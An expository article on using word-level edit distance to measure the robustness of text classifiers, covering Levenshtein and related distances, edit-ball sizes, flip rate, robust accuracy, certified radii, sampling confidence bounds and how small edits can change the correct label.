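# Edit distance as a measure of robustness in text classification

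## Text classifiers, changed texts and the counting of edits

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news items by topic or judge whether a review is favourable. Developers usually test a classifier by its accuracy, the share of ordinary texts that it labels correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how the classifier responds when someone changes a few words, as a spammer might to get past a filter. Robustness is how well a classifier's labels hold up under such changes. One way to measure it is to count the word insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the changed text from the original, known as the edit distance, and report how often the label stays the same at each count.

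A sentiment model might classify film reviews as "positive" or "negative", and return "positive" for "the film was good". A perturbation is a changed version of the input, such as "the movie was really good", used to test whether the prediction changes. If the model now returns "negative", it has made an error, and it would be useful to know how large a change caused it.

The size of a change to an image is easy to state. A digital image of a given size is a fixed-length list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in one colour. A researcher can add a tiny amount to every number, then half that amount, and describe each change by the largest difference at any pixel. Text has no such scale. Nothing lies a tenth of the way from "film" to "movie", and inserting a word shifts everything after it, so the two texts no longer line up position by position. In *CERT-ED*, which presents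 a method for proving text classifiers robust, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) say that one leading technique from image work was hard to adapt because text is discrete. Neural classifiers do convert words into lists of numbers internally, but a small change to the numbers for "film" generally produces numbers that match no word and so cannot be typed.

Researchers count whole edits, each of which is the insertion, deletion or substitution of a single unit. The unit here is a word, though some studies count characters or the word fragments that a model uses internally. The count is crude, because replacing "film" with either "movie" or "toothpaste" counts as one edit.

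### Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Counted in words, the distance between "the film was good" and "the movie was really good" is 2, because "movie" replaces "film" and "really" is inserted. One edit is not enough, because the second text is a word longer and so requires an insertion, which would leave "film" in place.

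For longer texts a recurrence replaces inspection. Let s be the first text and t the second, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of s and the first j words of t. Turning i words into an empty text takes i deletions, and turning an empty text into j words takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

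where c is 0 if word i of s is the same as word j of t, and 1 otherwise. The first term deletes the last word of s, the second inserts the last word of t, and the third pairs the two last words with each other, free of charge if they match and at the price of a substitution if they differ. For the running example the values are:

| | (empty) | the | movie | was | really | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
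| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **film** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **was** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **good** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The distance between the full texts is in the bottom right corner, and tracing back from there recovers the edits. The 2 in the corner comes diagonally from the 2 at "was" and "really", since "good" matches "good". That 2 comes from the 1 on its left, and this step is the insertion of "really". The 1 comes diagonally from the 1 at "film" and "movie", which reflects the substitution of "movie" for "film". For texts of m and n units, the computation takes roughly m × n steps, as *Generalizing the Mean and Variance to Categorical Data Using Metrics* (2014) notes. This is trivial for a film review.

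The distance comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. In 1950 Richard Hamming measured the distance between two strings of binary digits by the number of positions at which they differ, and used this measure to build codes from which a receiver can recover a message despite a wrong digit. Levenshtein introduced his distance in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals* (1965). According to *Levenshtein Distance, Sequence Comparison and Biological Database Search* (Berger, Waterman and Yu, 2020), his main interest was to extend Hamming's results to channels that also drop digits or add spurious ones. Researchers in several fields independently discovered the table method between 1968 and 1975. Berger and colleagues also describe a way to picture the result, which biologists use for DNA. The texts are padded with gaps so that they line up, here with an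 empty slot before "good" in the shorter one, and the distance is the number of slots at which the padded texts differ.

### Edits performed and minimum distance

A program that perturbs texts usually counts its edits. This count can be larger than the distance between the original and the final text, because later edits can overwrite or undo earlier ones. For example, if the program changes "the film was good" to "the movie was good" and then to "the picture was good", it has made two edits, but the final text is at distance 1 from the original. If it inserts "really" and then deletes it, it has also made two edits, but the distance is 0.

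The edit distance cannot exceed the number of edits the program performed, because it is the minimum over all sequences of edits that connect the two texts, and the program's sequence is one of them. The same reasoning gives the triangle inequality, which *Generalizing the Mean and Variance to Categorical Data Using Metrics* derives in one line. The distance from a first text to a third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third, because one way to turn the first text into the third is to turn it into the second along the way.

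How much this matters depends on the length of the text. Suppose a program makes ten random substitutions in a 38-word text and picks the position afresh each time. Some positions may come up more than once, so the expected number of positions changed is 38 × (1 − (37/38)^10), or about 8.9. Four such substitutions in the four-word example change only 4 × (1 − (3/4)^4), or about 2.7, positions on average, and roughly nine times out of ten they change two or three. An experimenter who labelled those perturbations "distance 4" would mostly be reporting results for smaller distances, and would probably make the classifier look more stable at distance 4 than it is. One easy remedy is for the program to choose distinct positions from the start, which removes nearly all of the discrepancy. Another is to compute the distance from the original to the finished text and sort the results by that.

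### Hamming distance, swaps and other choices of edit

Different sets of allowed operations give different distances. Hamming distance allows only substitutions. It counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ and is undefined for texts of unequal length. Frederick Damerau, who worked on spelling correction in the early 1960s, treated a swap of two neighbouring letters as a single error, alongside insertion, deletion and substitution, because people often make that mistake when typing. Applied to words, his variant (usually called Damerau–Levenshtein distance) counts a swap of two adjacent words as one edit. A fourth distance allows only insertions and deletions. Levenshtein introduced this one too, also for binary strings, according to *Alternative Metrics* (2019).

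Measured from "the film was good", the four distances come out as follows:

| Changed text | Levenshtein | Hamming | Damerau | Insertions and deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| the film good was | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| was the film good | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| the movie was really good | 2 | undefined | 2 | 3 |

The second row shows a swap of two adjacent words. Its Levenshtein distance is 2, whether one substitutes both words or deletes "was" and inserts it again at the end, so the distance alone does not show which edits somebody made. The Hamming distance is also 2, but the Damerau distance is 1. A sentiment model that changes its label on "the film good was" has therefore failed at distance 1 by Damerau's count and at distance 2 by Levenshtein's, although the model and the text are the same.

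In the third row, "was" has moved to the front. Levenshtein distance counts the move as one deletion and one insertion, while Hamming distance counts a mismatch at every position the move shifted. Hamming distance is never smaller than Levenshtein distance for texts of equal length, and it can be far larger when a long stretch of text shifts by one word.

Much of this variety comes from how the distances weight each type of edit. *Isometry groups of formal languages for generalized Levenshtein distances* (2022) defines a family of distances with one weight for insertions and deletions and another for substitutions. With both weights at 1, the result is Levenshtein distance. If the substitution weight is raised to 2, a substitution counts the same as a deletion followed by an insertion, and the result is the distance in the last column. If the substitution weight is 1 and the weight of insertions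 and deletions grows without limit, the distance approaches Hamming distance for texts of equal length and infinity for texts of different lengths.

Some programs described as computing Damerau's distance use a simplified version that forbids editing the same stretch of text twice. For example, "was good" can be turned into "good it was" with two edits, by swapping the words and then inserting "it" between them. The simplified version returns 3 because it does not allow an insertion inside a stretch that has already been swapped. Its values therefore break the triangle inequality: the distance is 1 from "was good" to "good was" and 1 from "good was" to "good it was", but 3 from "was good" to "good it was".

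Limits on edits can be ambiguous too. *Alternative Metrics* distinguishes a limit on the total number of insertions and deletions from a separate limit on each kind, and shows that the two lead to different distances. For example, "the film good was" and "the film was really very good" are both two edits away, but a limit of at most one insertion and at most one deletion allows only the first, because the second takes two insertions. From here on, "edit distance" alone means Levenshtein distance between sequences of words, and k is its value.

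### The edit ball and its size

The edit ball of radius k around a text is the set of all texts within edit distance k of it, including the text itself. For example, "the movie was good" is at distance 1 from "the film was good", so it lies in the ball of radius 2 but is not at distance exactly 2. A researcher who writes "at k = 2" may mean either within distance 2 or at distance exactly 2.

With substitutions only, counting the ball is simple. Let the text have n words and the vocabulary V words. A text that differs from the original at exactly i positions results from choosing the i positions, for which there are C(n, i) possibilities (the binomial coefficient), and putting one of the V − 1 other words at each of them. Different choices always give different texts, so the ball of radius k holds

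C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)(V − 1) + C(n, 2)(V − 1)^2 + … + C(n, k)(V − 1)^k

texts, which is the sum of C(n, i)(V − 1)^i for i from 0 to k.

Realistic values for n and V come from the experiments of Huang and colleagues. One of their datasets, AG-News, contains short news items to be classified by topic, with an average length of 37.8 words. They assume a vocabulary of 50,265, which matches that of RoBERTa, the language model behind their classifier. With n = 38, V = 50,265 and k = 2, the three terms are 1, 38 × 50,264 = 1,910,032, and 703 × 50,264^2 ≈ 1.776 × 10^12, which add up to about 1.8 × 10^12 texts. This agrees with the figure Huang and colleagues give for an earlier, substitution-only method, whose guarantee for the median AG-News text reaches radius 2 and covers 10^12.25 (about 1.8 × 10^12) texts.

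Only about one in a million of these texts is at distance 0 or 1, so a text drawn uniformly at random from those within distance 2 is almost always at distance exactly 2.

Allowing insertions and deletions makes the ball larger and its texts harder to count, because different edits can produce the same text. "The film was good" has five gaps where any of 50,265 words can be inserted, which gives 251,325 insertions. These produce only 251,321 different texts, because inserting a second "film" before the first gives the same result as inserting it after, and the same is true of the other three words. Adding the 201,056 substitutions, the four deletions and the original gives 452,382 texts within distance 1 of a four-word sentence. Such duplicates become more common as k grows. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound on the size of the Levenshtein ball, since the exact count takes a lot of computation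 and would, by their estimate, raise the figure by only about one order of magnitude.

Suppose now that somebody wants to settle the matter by running the classifier on every text in the ball, at a speed of 1,000 texts a second. For a 38-word text, with substitutions only:

| k | Texts within k | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 million | 32 minutes |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 56 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 34 million years |

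Faster hardware raises the limit by perhaps one edit, because each further edit multiplies the work by several hundred thousand. Restricting replacements to a short list helps more. With only eight allowed substitutes per word, the ball of radius 2 shrinks to 45,297 texts, which a computer can check in under a minute. Even then, letting all 38 words vary at once gives 9^38 texts, or about 10^36.

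Checking every text in the ball is therefore infeasible unless k is very small. Researchers can instead draw a random sample of perturbations and count how many change the label. They can also attack the classifier, which means searching for a single perturbation that changes the label, or try to prove from how the classifier computes its predictions that no perturbation in the ball does so.

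## Why results are grouped by distance, and what stability at distance k means

After running a classifier on thousands of perturbations, a tester can report the share that left the label unchanged, either as a single number or separately for each edit distance k. Grouping the results by k takes almost no extra work, and there are four good reasons to do it, though each comes with a condition.

### Reasons for sorting by k

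Grouping results by k separates the effect of how much a text was edited from the effect of which edits were used. Suppose a tester finds that deleting words changes the label more often than substituting them, but the program deleted three words at a time and substituted only one. Deletion may be more harmful, or three edits may do more damage than one. Comparing both operations at the same k distinguishes these explanations. *SALMAN* (2025), which ranks texts by how fragile a language model's response to them is, also controls for distance. It applied deletions, insertions and swaps to the 1% of texts ranked most robust and the 1% ranked most fragile, keeping the Levenshtein distance equal across the two groups. The model's outputs shifted more for the fragile texts, which unequal amounts of editing cannot explain.

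The same k changes a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Substituting two words changes half of "the film was good" but only about 0.5% of an average 385-word article in SatNews, a dataset for detecting unreliable news. A report of results at k = 2 should therefore also give the text length and the type of edit.

Grouping results by distance also shows where a model starts to fail. Two models tested on equal numbers of perturbations at each distance from k = 1 to 5 can both have a pooled flip rate of 10%, even though only one ever changes its label after a single edit. The first changes its label on 10% of perturbations at every distance, while the second changes its label only at k = 5, on half of them. The pooled rate also depends on how many perturbations the tester chooses at each distance. If 60% of them were at k = 5, the same two models would have pooled rates of 10% and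 30%.

Researchers working on images ran into this problem too, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the size of the change. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked image classifiers at three limits on how far any pixel value could move: 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255 of its range. A classifier with ordinary training was wrong on 60% of images at the smallest limit, 99% at the middle one and 100% at the largest. A test at 4/255 alone would have shown that it fails on almost every image, but not that it withstood smaller changes on 40% of them. The paper also examined 22 conference papers on the subject from 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at a single limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) still criticises current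 image benchmarks for this practice.

Stating k also limits a claim of robustness. One counterexample refutes "no change of up to three words alters this label", whereas it is hard to say what would refute "this classifier is robust". Huang and colleagues give the example of a spam message whose label their method guarantees up to distance 3. An attacking program had inserted two words into the message to get it past an unprotected model. The altered message is at distance 2, so the guarantee covers it, but would not cover a version with four insertions.

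The distance limit k means little without a statement of which edits are allowed. A guarantee that covers only substitutions no longer applies once a single word is inserted, however large its radius. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, found that attack methods agree little on which texts are easiest to attack, and attributed this to the different restrictions each method places on its changes.

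Finally, results sorted by k have the same form as a mathematical guarantee. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, a method for proving robustness on texts of varying length, state their goal as

f(z) = f(x) for every z in B_r(x)

where f(x) is the label the classifier gives to text x and B_r(x) is the edit ball of radius r around x. Test results sorted by k can share an axis with proofs of this kind. The two still need the same allowed edits, and sometimes the same direction of editing. With deletions only, "the film was good" is one edit away from "the film was", but no number of deletions leads back.

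### The measures and their formulas

Fix the allowed edits, and let y be the correct label of x. The flip rate at k is the share of sampled perturbations at distance exactly k that change the predicted label. For n sampled perturbations z of a text x,

flip rate at k = (number of sampled z with f(z) ≠ f(x)) / n

For a collection of texts, the tester averages this over the texts. One minus the flip rate is the average stability at k.

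The minimal flip distance of a text is the smallest number of edits with which anybody could change its label:

m(x) = the smallest k at which some allowed z has f(z) ≠ f(x)

If no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label, m(x) is infinite. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines an image classifier's robustness at a single image in the same way, and notes that the definition does not use the correct label. A tester can therefore apply it to unlabelled texts if the computation is feasible.

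Robust accuracy does depend on the correct label. For N texts,

RA(k) = (number of texts with f(z) = y for every allowed z within distance k) / N

The unaltered text is always within distance k, so a text the classifier gets wrong before any edits counts as a failure at every k. Distance 0 allows no edits, so RA(0) is ordinary accuracy.

A certified radius r(x) is a distance within which a proof guarantees that f(z) = f(x) for every allowed z. It must be smaller than the minimal flip distance m(x), so r(x) ≤ m(x) − 1, and it may be much smaller if the proof method is weak. Some proofs also use estimates from random samples. For example, Huang and colleagues computed the radii in their CERT-ED experiments at 95% confidence.

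When the minimal flip distance is plotted against k, the curve shows the share of texts whose value exceeds k. For the certified radius, the curve usually shows the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose radius is at least k. This share is called certified or verified accuracy. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports a verified accuracy of 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2 on the AG-News topics, with edits counted in characters. These figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy, since some of the remaining texts may be stable even though the method cannot prove it.

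### From minimal flip distances to a curve

The minimal flip distances of a set of texts determine the whole robust-accuracy curve. Give each misclassified text the value 0 and every other text its minimal flip distance. RA(k) is then the share of texts with a value above k, which is how Scionis and colleagues define the curve for images. Suppose that ten texts have the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6:

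| k | Texts with value k | Robust accuracy at k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 0% |

At each k the curve drops by the share of texts whose value is exactly k. The last column adds up to 250%, or 2.5. This equals the average of the ten values because a text with value v counts as a success at v distances, from 0 to v − 1. The area under the curve is therefore an average number of edits. It's a convenient summary, but ten texts that all failed at 2 or 3 edits could have the same average.

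Nobody knows m(x) for most texts. An attack that changes a label with four edits shows only that m(x) is at most 4, so a curve drawn from attack results lies on or above the true curve. A curve drawn from certified radii lies on or below it, apart from any statistical error in the radii.

Robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as k grows, because the ball of radius 3 contains every text in the ball of radius 2. A perturbation that breaks the classifier at k = 2 therefore also breaks it at k = 3. A measured curve can still rise if the tester runs a separate attack at each k, because the attack at k = 3 may miss a perturbation that the attack at k = 2 found. The tester can prevent this by counting each successful perturbation at all larger distances too.

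The flip rate at exactly k can rise or fall as k grows, because the texts at distance 2 are different from those at distance 1, and edits can cancel out. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that inserting the word "online" repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news. Suppose the only allowed edits to a business item are to put "online" at the front and "bank" at the end, and that "bank" moves the prediction back towards business. One of the two texts at distance 1 changes the label, so the flip rate there is 50%. The only text at distance 2 contains both words and keeps the label, so the flip rate there is 0%. The item still counts as a failure in the robust accuracy at k = 2, because the version with "online" alone is within distance 2.

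### Average stability and the worst case

Flip rate and robust accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders at the same k. Suppose two models both correctly classify the same 100 texts, and each text has 50 allowed neighbours at distance 1. Model A changes its label on exactly one neighbour of every text. Model B changes its label on half the neighbours of 10 texts and on none of the neighbours of the other 90. Model A has the better flip rate (2% against 5%) but the worse robust accuracy (0% against 90%).

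| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate at k = 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Average stability at k = 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy at k = 1 | 0% | 90% |

Model A is the better choice if the edits are accidental, such as a stray word, and each text has only one. But someone who is trying to change the label and can check all 50 neighbours will succeed on every text with Model A and on one text in ten with Model B.

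Someone who tries a few random edits per text and stops at the first success falls between these two situations. If they make up to t tries, each drawn afresh from the 50 neighbours, they succeed on a share 1 − 0.98^t of texts for Model A and 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^t) for Model B. With one try, the shares are 2% and 5%. With five, they are nearly equal, at 9.6% and 9.7%. From the sixth try onwards, the ranking reverses and Model A is the weaker model.

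Similar reversals occur in real measurements. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly and asked a vision-language model the same multiple-choice questions about them. They counted the share of trials in which the answer changed and the share of pictures with at least one changed answer. Rescaling changed 7.9% of answers and affected 7.9% of pictures. Shifting the picture horizontally or vertically changed fewer answers (6.2%) but affected more pictures (16.8%). Across all types of alteration, the shares were 7.9% and 37.6%. The share of pictures with at least one change grows with the number of altered versions tried, so it is comparable only between tests that try the same number. Testing one altered version per picture would produce equal shares, as seen for rescaling.

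### Single-word changes: κ and ρ

Xu and colleagues studied substitutions at k = 1 with two measures, both computed only on texts that the classifier labels correctly. The first, κ(w), belongs to a single word w. It is the share of texts whose label w can change by replacing one of their words, at whatever position works. The second, ρ, belongs to the classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a vocabulary word for which no position changes the label. A theorem links the two. For a vocabulary of V words,

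ρ = 1 − (1/V) × (sum of κ(w) over all V words)

The average of κ(w) over all words is 1 − ρ. This follows from a table with a row for each text and a column for each word, where an entry is 1 if the word can change the text's label at some position and 0 otherwise. κ(w) is the average of the column for w, and 1 − ρ is the average of the whole table. All columns have the same length, so averaging the column averages gives the average of the table.

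Xu and colleagues computed the exact values for two classifiers built on the language model BERT, one for news topics and one for film reviews. They tried every word in a vocabulary of about 30,000 at every position, which took 197 hours for news and 115 hours for reviews on one graphics processor. ρ was 90.9% on news and 83.8% on reviews, so an average word could change the label of 9.1% of the news texts and 16.2% of the reviews. The weakness was widespread, since 95% of the words could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the reviews. The most damaging 0.1% of words could change up to 38.7% of the news labels and 49.4% of the review labels.

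ρ takes the worst case over positions and the average over words, which puts it between the two kinds of measure. A random substitution picks its position at random as well, so average stability under random single substitutions is at least as high as ρ. On the news texts such substitutions would therefore change at most 9.1% of labels.

The classifiers do much worse in the worst case over words. Xu and colleagues also built an attack that replaces one word with one of the 50 words with the highest estimated κ. Counting only changes that kept the sentence similar by an automatic measure, the attack changed the label of 82.7% of the correctly classified news texts and 93.5% of the reviews. The news classifier's ordinary accuracy was 93.7%, so its robust accuracy at k = 1 is at most 93.7% × 17.3%, or about 16%. The same calculation gives an upper bound of less than 6% for the reviews. These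 classifiers resemble Model A in that almost every text has a single-word change that alters its label, even though most single-word changes don't.

Their attempts to repair the review classifier include a reversal of the ranking. Each row below is the same BERT classifier after a different kind of extra training, with ρ estimated on the test texts:

| Extra training | ρ | Success rate of the one-word attack |
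|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| Texts with random word replacements | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Texts altered by an attack called A2T | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| The method of Xu and colleagues | 83.1% | 61.8% |

Training on random replacements gave a higher ρ than training on A2T's texts, but left the classifier much more vulnerable to the attack. A2T lowered the attack's success rate by 24 percentage points without raising ρ. The estimates of ρ are upper bounds because the search behind them can miss harmful words. The difference between 76.2% and 77.2% is too small to interpret. The method of Xu and colleagues did best on both measures, so improving one need not worsen the other.

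### Stable predictions can be wrong

Stability compares a prediction with an earlier prediction by the same model, and both may be wrong. A spam filter that labels every message "not spam" has a flip rate of 0% at every k and an infinite minimal flip distance for every message. Its robust accuracy does show that the filter is useless, because it is only 50% at every k if half the messages are spam.

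Comparing accuracy before and after the edits can also understate how many answers changed, because changes in opposite directions offset each other. When Wani and colleagues shifted their pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. The number of correct answers fell by only 76, although at least 1,312 answers had changed. A flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

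Many studies avoid the problem by testing only texts that the model classifies correctly, as Xu and colleagues do for κ, ρ and the attack's success rate. This changes the denominator from all texts to the correctly classified ones. Suppose one model classifies 80 of 100 texts correctly and 40 of these withstand every allowed single edit, while another classifies 60 correctly and 36 of these withstand every edit. The first model has higher robust accuracy, 40% to 36%, but the second has a higher share of correctly classified texts that withstand every edit, 60% to 50%. Multiplying that share by ordinary accuracy gives robust accuracy, so a reader can convert one into the other if the study also reports ordinary accuracy. The two models are also tested on different sets of texts, and the less accurate model may not be tested on the difficult ones.

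### What a sample of perturbations can show

Suppose a tester draws 100 random perturbations of one text at edit distance k and none of them changes the label. The observed stability is 100%, but the true share of stable perturbations could be lower. If the true share is p, the chance of 100 stable results in a row is p^100, which falls to 5% at p = 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.970. The tester can state with 95% confidence that the average stability of this text at this k is at least 97%. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation to samples in which some perturbations change the label. Its lower bound is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a 5% chance. With one label change in 100, the bound drops to about 95.3%.

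The same sample provides almost no information about the worst case. A 38-word text has 1.91 million possible single-word substitutions, so a stability of 97% would still mean about 56,000 harmful ones. If only one were harmful, 100 random draws would have roughly a 1 in 19,000 chance of including it. Even for a text of Model A with one harmful neighbour in 50, 100 draws would produce no flip about 13% of the time.

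Andrew (2026) applies these bounds in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* and shows how the sample size can decide the result. The systems in her study read synthetic clinical notes and classify whether a diagnosis came before, after or at the same time as a treatment. She made 100 perturbed versions of each sampled note with 1 or 2 edits, such as synonyms, inserted tokens, altered abbreviations and the character errors typical of scanned documents. She then computed separate one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds for the stability of the predicted relation and of the evidence the system selected for it. She split the permitted error probability equally between the two bounds and counted a note as "certified" if both reached a required level.

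For the system based on BERT, the required level was 99% and the permitted error probability was 1%, or 0.5% for each bound. Even if all 100 perturbations gave stable results, the lower bound would be only 94.8%, so none of the 30 notes could pass. Andrew points out that a perfectly stable note would have needed 528 perturbations, and that the resulting pass rate of 0% is not an estimate of robustness. For a large language model, she required 95% with a permitted error probability of 5%. The highest possible lower bound with 100 perturbations was 96.4%, and 72 perturbations would have been enough for a perfectly stable note. In the version that always gave an answer, 5 of 20 notes passed.

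"Certified" here describes average stability under one program's random edits. This is much weaker than a certified radius, since a certified note may still have a harmful neighbour at distance 1. The results also pool 1 and 2 edits, so they don't show whether the unstable notes began to fail at distance 1 or 2.

Andrew did not treat the perturbations as independent samples of patients, for a reason that matters to any average over texts. Perturbations of one text share nearly all their words, and when the model is undecided on a text, many of them will flip together. Suppose a tester examines Model B with 100 random perturbations of each of 30 texts, drawn at random from a large collection in which one text in ten is fragile. If the tester treats the 3,000 results as independent, the estimated flip rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The correct standard error is about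 2.8 points, seven times as large, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from how many of the 30 texts are fragile.

About one time in 24, the 30 texts include no fragile text. All 3,000 results are then stable, and the formula for independent draws gives a lower bound of 99.9% for a model whose true average stability is 95%. Treating the draws as independent would do no harm with Model A, where every text has the same flip rate, but the tester can't know in advance which kind of model they are testing.

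A safer procedure is to compute a flip rate for each text and base the standard error on how much these rates vary between texts. Adding texts also reduces the standard error more than adding perturbations of the same texts. For Model B, using 3,000 texts with one perturbation each would lower the standard error to 0.4 points with the same total number of perturbations, but the tester would learn very little about any single text.

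## When a small edit changes the correct answer

Flip rate, robust accuracy and certified radius all treat a constant label as the desired result. That makes sense only if the correct label is constant too. With c(x) for the correct label of a text x, the premise is

c(z) = c(x) for every z in B_k(x)

where B_k(x) is the edit ball of radius k around x. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey, describe this as the usual assumption in research on images and note that a similar line of work on text follows it. A few neighbours of "the film was good" are enough to break it:

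| Text | Edits from "the film was good" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the film was not good | 1 | negative |
| the film was bad | 1 | negative |
| the film was toothpaste | 1 | none |
| this movie was good | 2 | positive |
| an enjoyable thriller | 4 | positive |
| it is false that the film was good | 4 | negative |

"This movie was good" means almost the same as the original but has a larger edit distance from it than "the film was not good", which means the opposite. The last two rows are equally far from the original but have opposite labels. Edit distance therefore doesn't rank texts by how much their meaning has changed.

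Inserting one word into "the film was good" gives "the film was not good", which changes the correct label from "positive" to "negative". A classifier that gives the same label to every text within distance 1 of the original must therefore be wrong on at least one of these two sentences.

The same reasoning limits how stable an accurate classifier can be. Suppose that x and z are d edits apart, that their correct labels differ, and that a classifier gets both right. Suppose also that its prediction is constant within distance r of x and within distance r′ of z. A shortest sequence of edits from x to z passes through texts at every distance from 0 to d, so if r + r′ were d or more, some text along the way would need both labels at once. Hence

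r + r′ ≤ d − 1

"The film was good" and "the film was not good" have opposite sentiments but differ by only one word edit (d = 1). A perfect sentiment classifier gives them different labels, so its robustness radius, the number of edits it can withstand without changing its label, is 0 for both sentences. If a tester allows all word edits, even this classifier fails on both sentences when one edit is permitted (k = 1).

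"The film was toothpaste" shows a different problem, because it has no correct label. In *The King is Naked*, a critique of robustness tests based on word substitution, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) imagine an ideal judge who labels every film review correctly and rejects any other text, such as a recipe for risotto. This judge would probably reject a large share of the 452,382 texts within one edit of "the film was good", since most words in a vocabulary make no sense in a given position in a sentence.

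### Sensitivity and block sensitivity

How often a small change reverses the correct label depends on the task. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured this with an idea from the theory of Boolean functions, which take a row of n binary digits and return one of two values. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is

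s(f, x) = the number of positions at which changing that digit alone changes f(x)

A majority vote among five digits has sensitivity 0 at 11111, because no single change alters the outcome, and sensitivity 3 at 11100, because changing any of the three 1s does. The parity function, which returns whether the number of 1s is even or odd, has the highest possible sensitivity at every input: n, the number of digits. Dividing the sensitivity by n gives the flip rate at distance 1 over all single-digit changes. For parity that rate is 100%, so a classifier that labels an input correctly and keeps that label after one edit is always wrong about the edited input.

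Words complicate the count. Each has thousands of possible substitutes, most of them implausible, and a change of meaning often takes a whole phrase. Hahn and colleagues therefore used block sensitivity, which divides the text into separate blocks of words and asks how many of them could each reverse the label on their own. For one block, a language model proposes ten replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. A classifier scores each resulting text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and the block's contribution is the variance of those scores. If all ten texts score +1, the variance is 0. If two of them score −1, it is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and an even split gives the maximum of 1. Block sensitivity is the largest total that any division into blocks P₁, …, Pₘ can reach:

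bs(f, x) = max Σ Var(f(X), where X agrees with x outside Pⱼ)

One example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". When the language model replaced only "gorgeous", it produced words such as "brilliant" and "charming" that kept the review positive, so that word added nothing to the review's block sensitivity. Replacing a longer stretch could produce "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", which is negative. The review's block sensitivity was 0.93. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" reached 1.88 because changes in three separate places could each reverse the label. One of those changes only replaced "funny" with "bleak".

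Trying every set of words is feasible only for short sentences, so these values come from a shortcut that gives lower bounds. On 20 sentences of 8 to 11 words, the shortcut averaged 1.35 and the full calculation averaged 1.59, and their rankings were nearly the same.

Hahn and colleagues compared 15 tasks. Judging the sentiment of reviews scored low, with most texts below 3, and so did distinguishing subjective from objective sentences. Three tasks that require reasoning scored highest. One of them is RTE, where the task is to decide whether one passage implies another. For example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Using models, the researchers found five separate places in the two texts where a change, such as replacing "Apple" with "Google", could break the implication.

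High scores might have come from brittle models rather than the task itself, so the researchers repeated the comparison with human labels. The difference between RTE and film reviews remained. They also asked 30 people to reverse labels by rewriting separate parts of a text, and participants found more such parts in RTE. Human judgments were needed because task sensitivity counts changes to the correct label, whereas an adversarial example, as usually defined, changes the model's output while the correct label stays the same.

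A low block sensitivity score doesn't make it safe to assume that a small edit preserves the correct label. Replacing one stretch of the review that scored 0.93 still makes it negative. Block sensitivity counts the blocks of text where a change can flip the label, and a single block can contain eight or more adjacent word fragments. The number of edits needed to flip the label once is the minimal flip distance.

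### Sentiment compared with topic and fake news

Sentiment nevertheless causes more trouble for edit-distance tests than topic or fake-news classification does. The 15 tasks included neither topic nor fake-news classification, so the explanation has to come from how the labels relate to words. "Positive" and "negative" are opposites, and English has many single words that turn one into the other, such as "not", "hardly" and "bad". Topics have no such opposites. "The striker did not score" is as much about sport as "the striker did score". A 38-word news item also tends to show its topic through several names, nouns and verbs, so an editor would usually have to change a number of them to change its topic from sport to business.

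Redundancy can also keep a small edit from changing a review's sentiment. Hahn and colleagues found higher sensitivity in reviews that mixed positive and negative phrases, while sentence length had no detectable effect once they accounted for the mixture. A long review that praises everything can stay positive after one "not" is added, but the same edit can reverse a four-word review or a balanced one whose verdict depends on its last clause.

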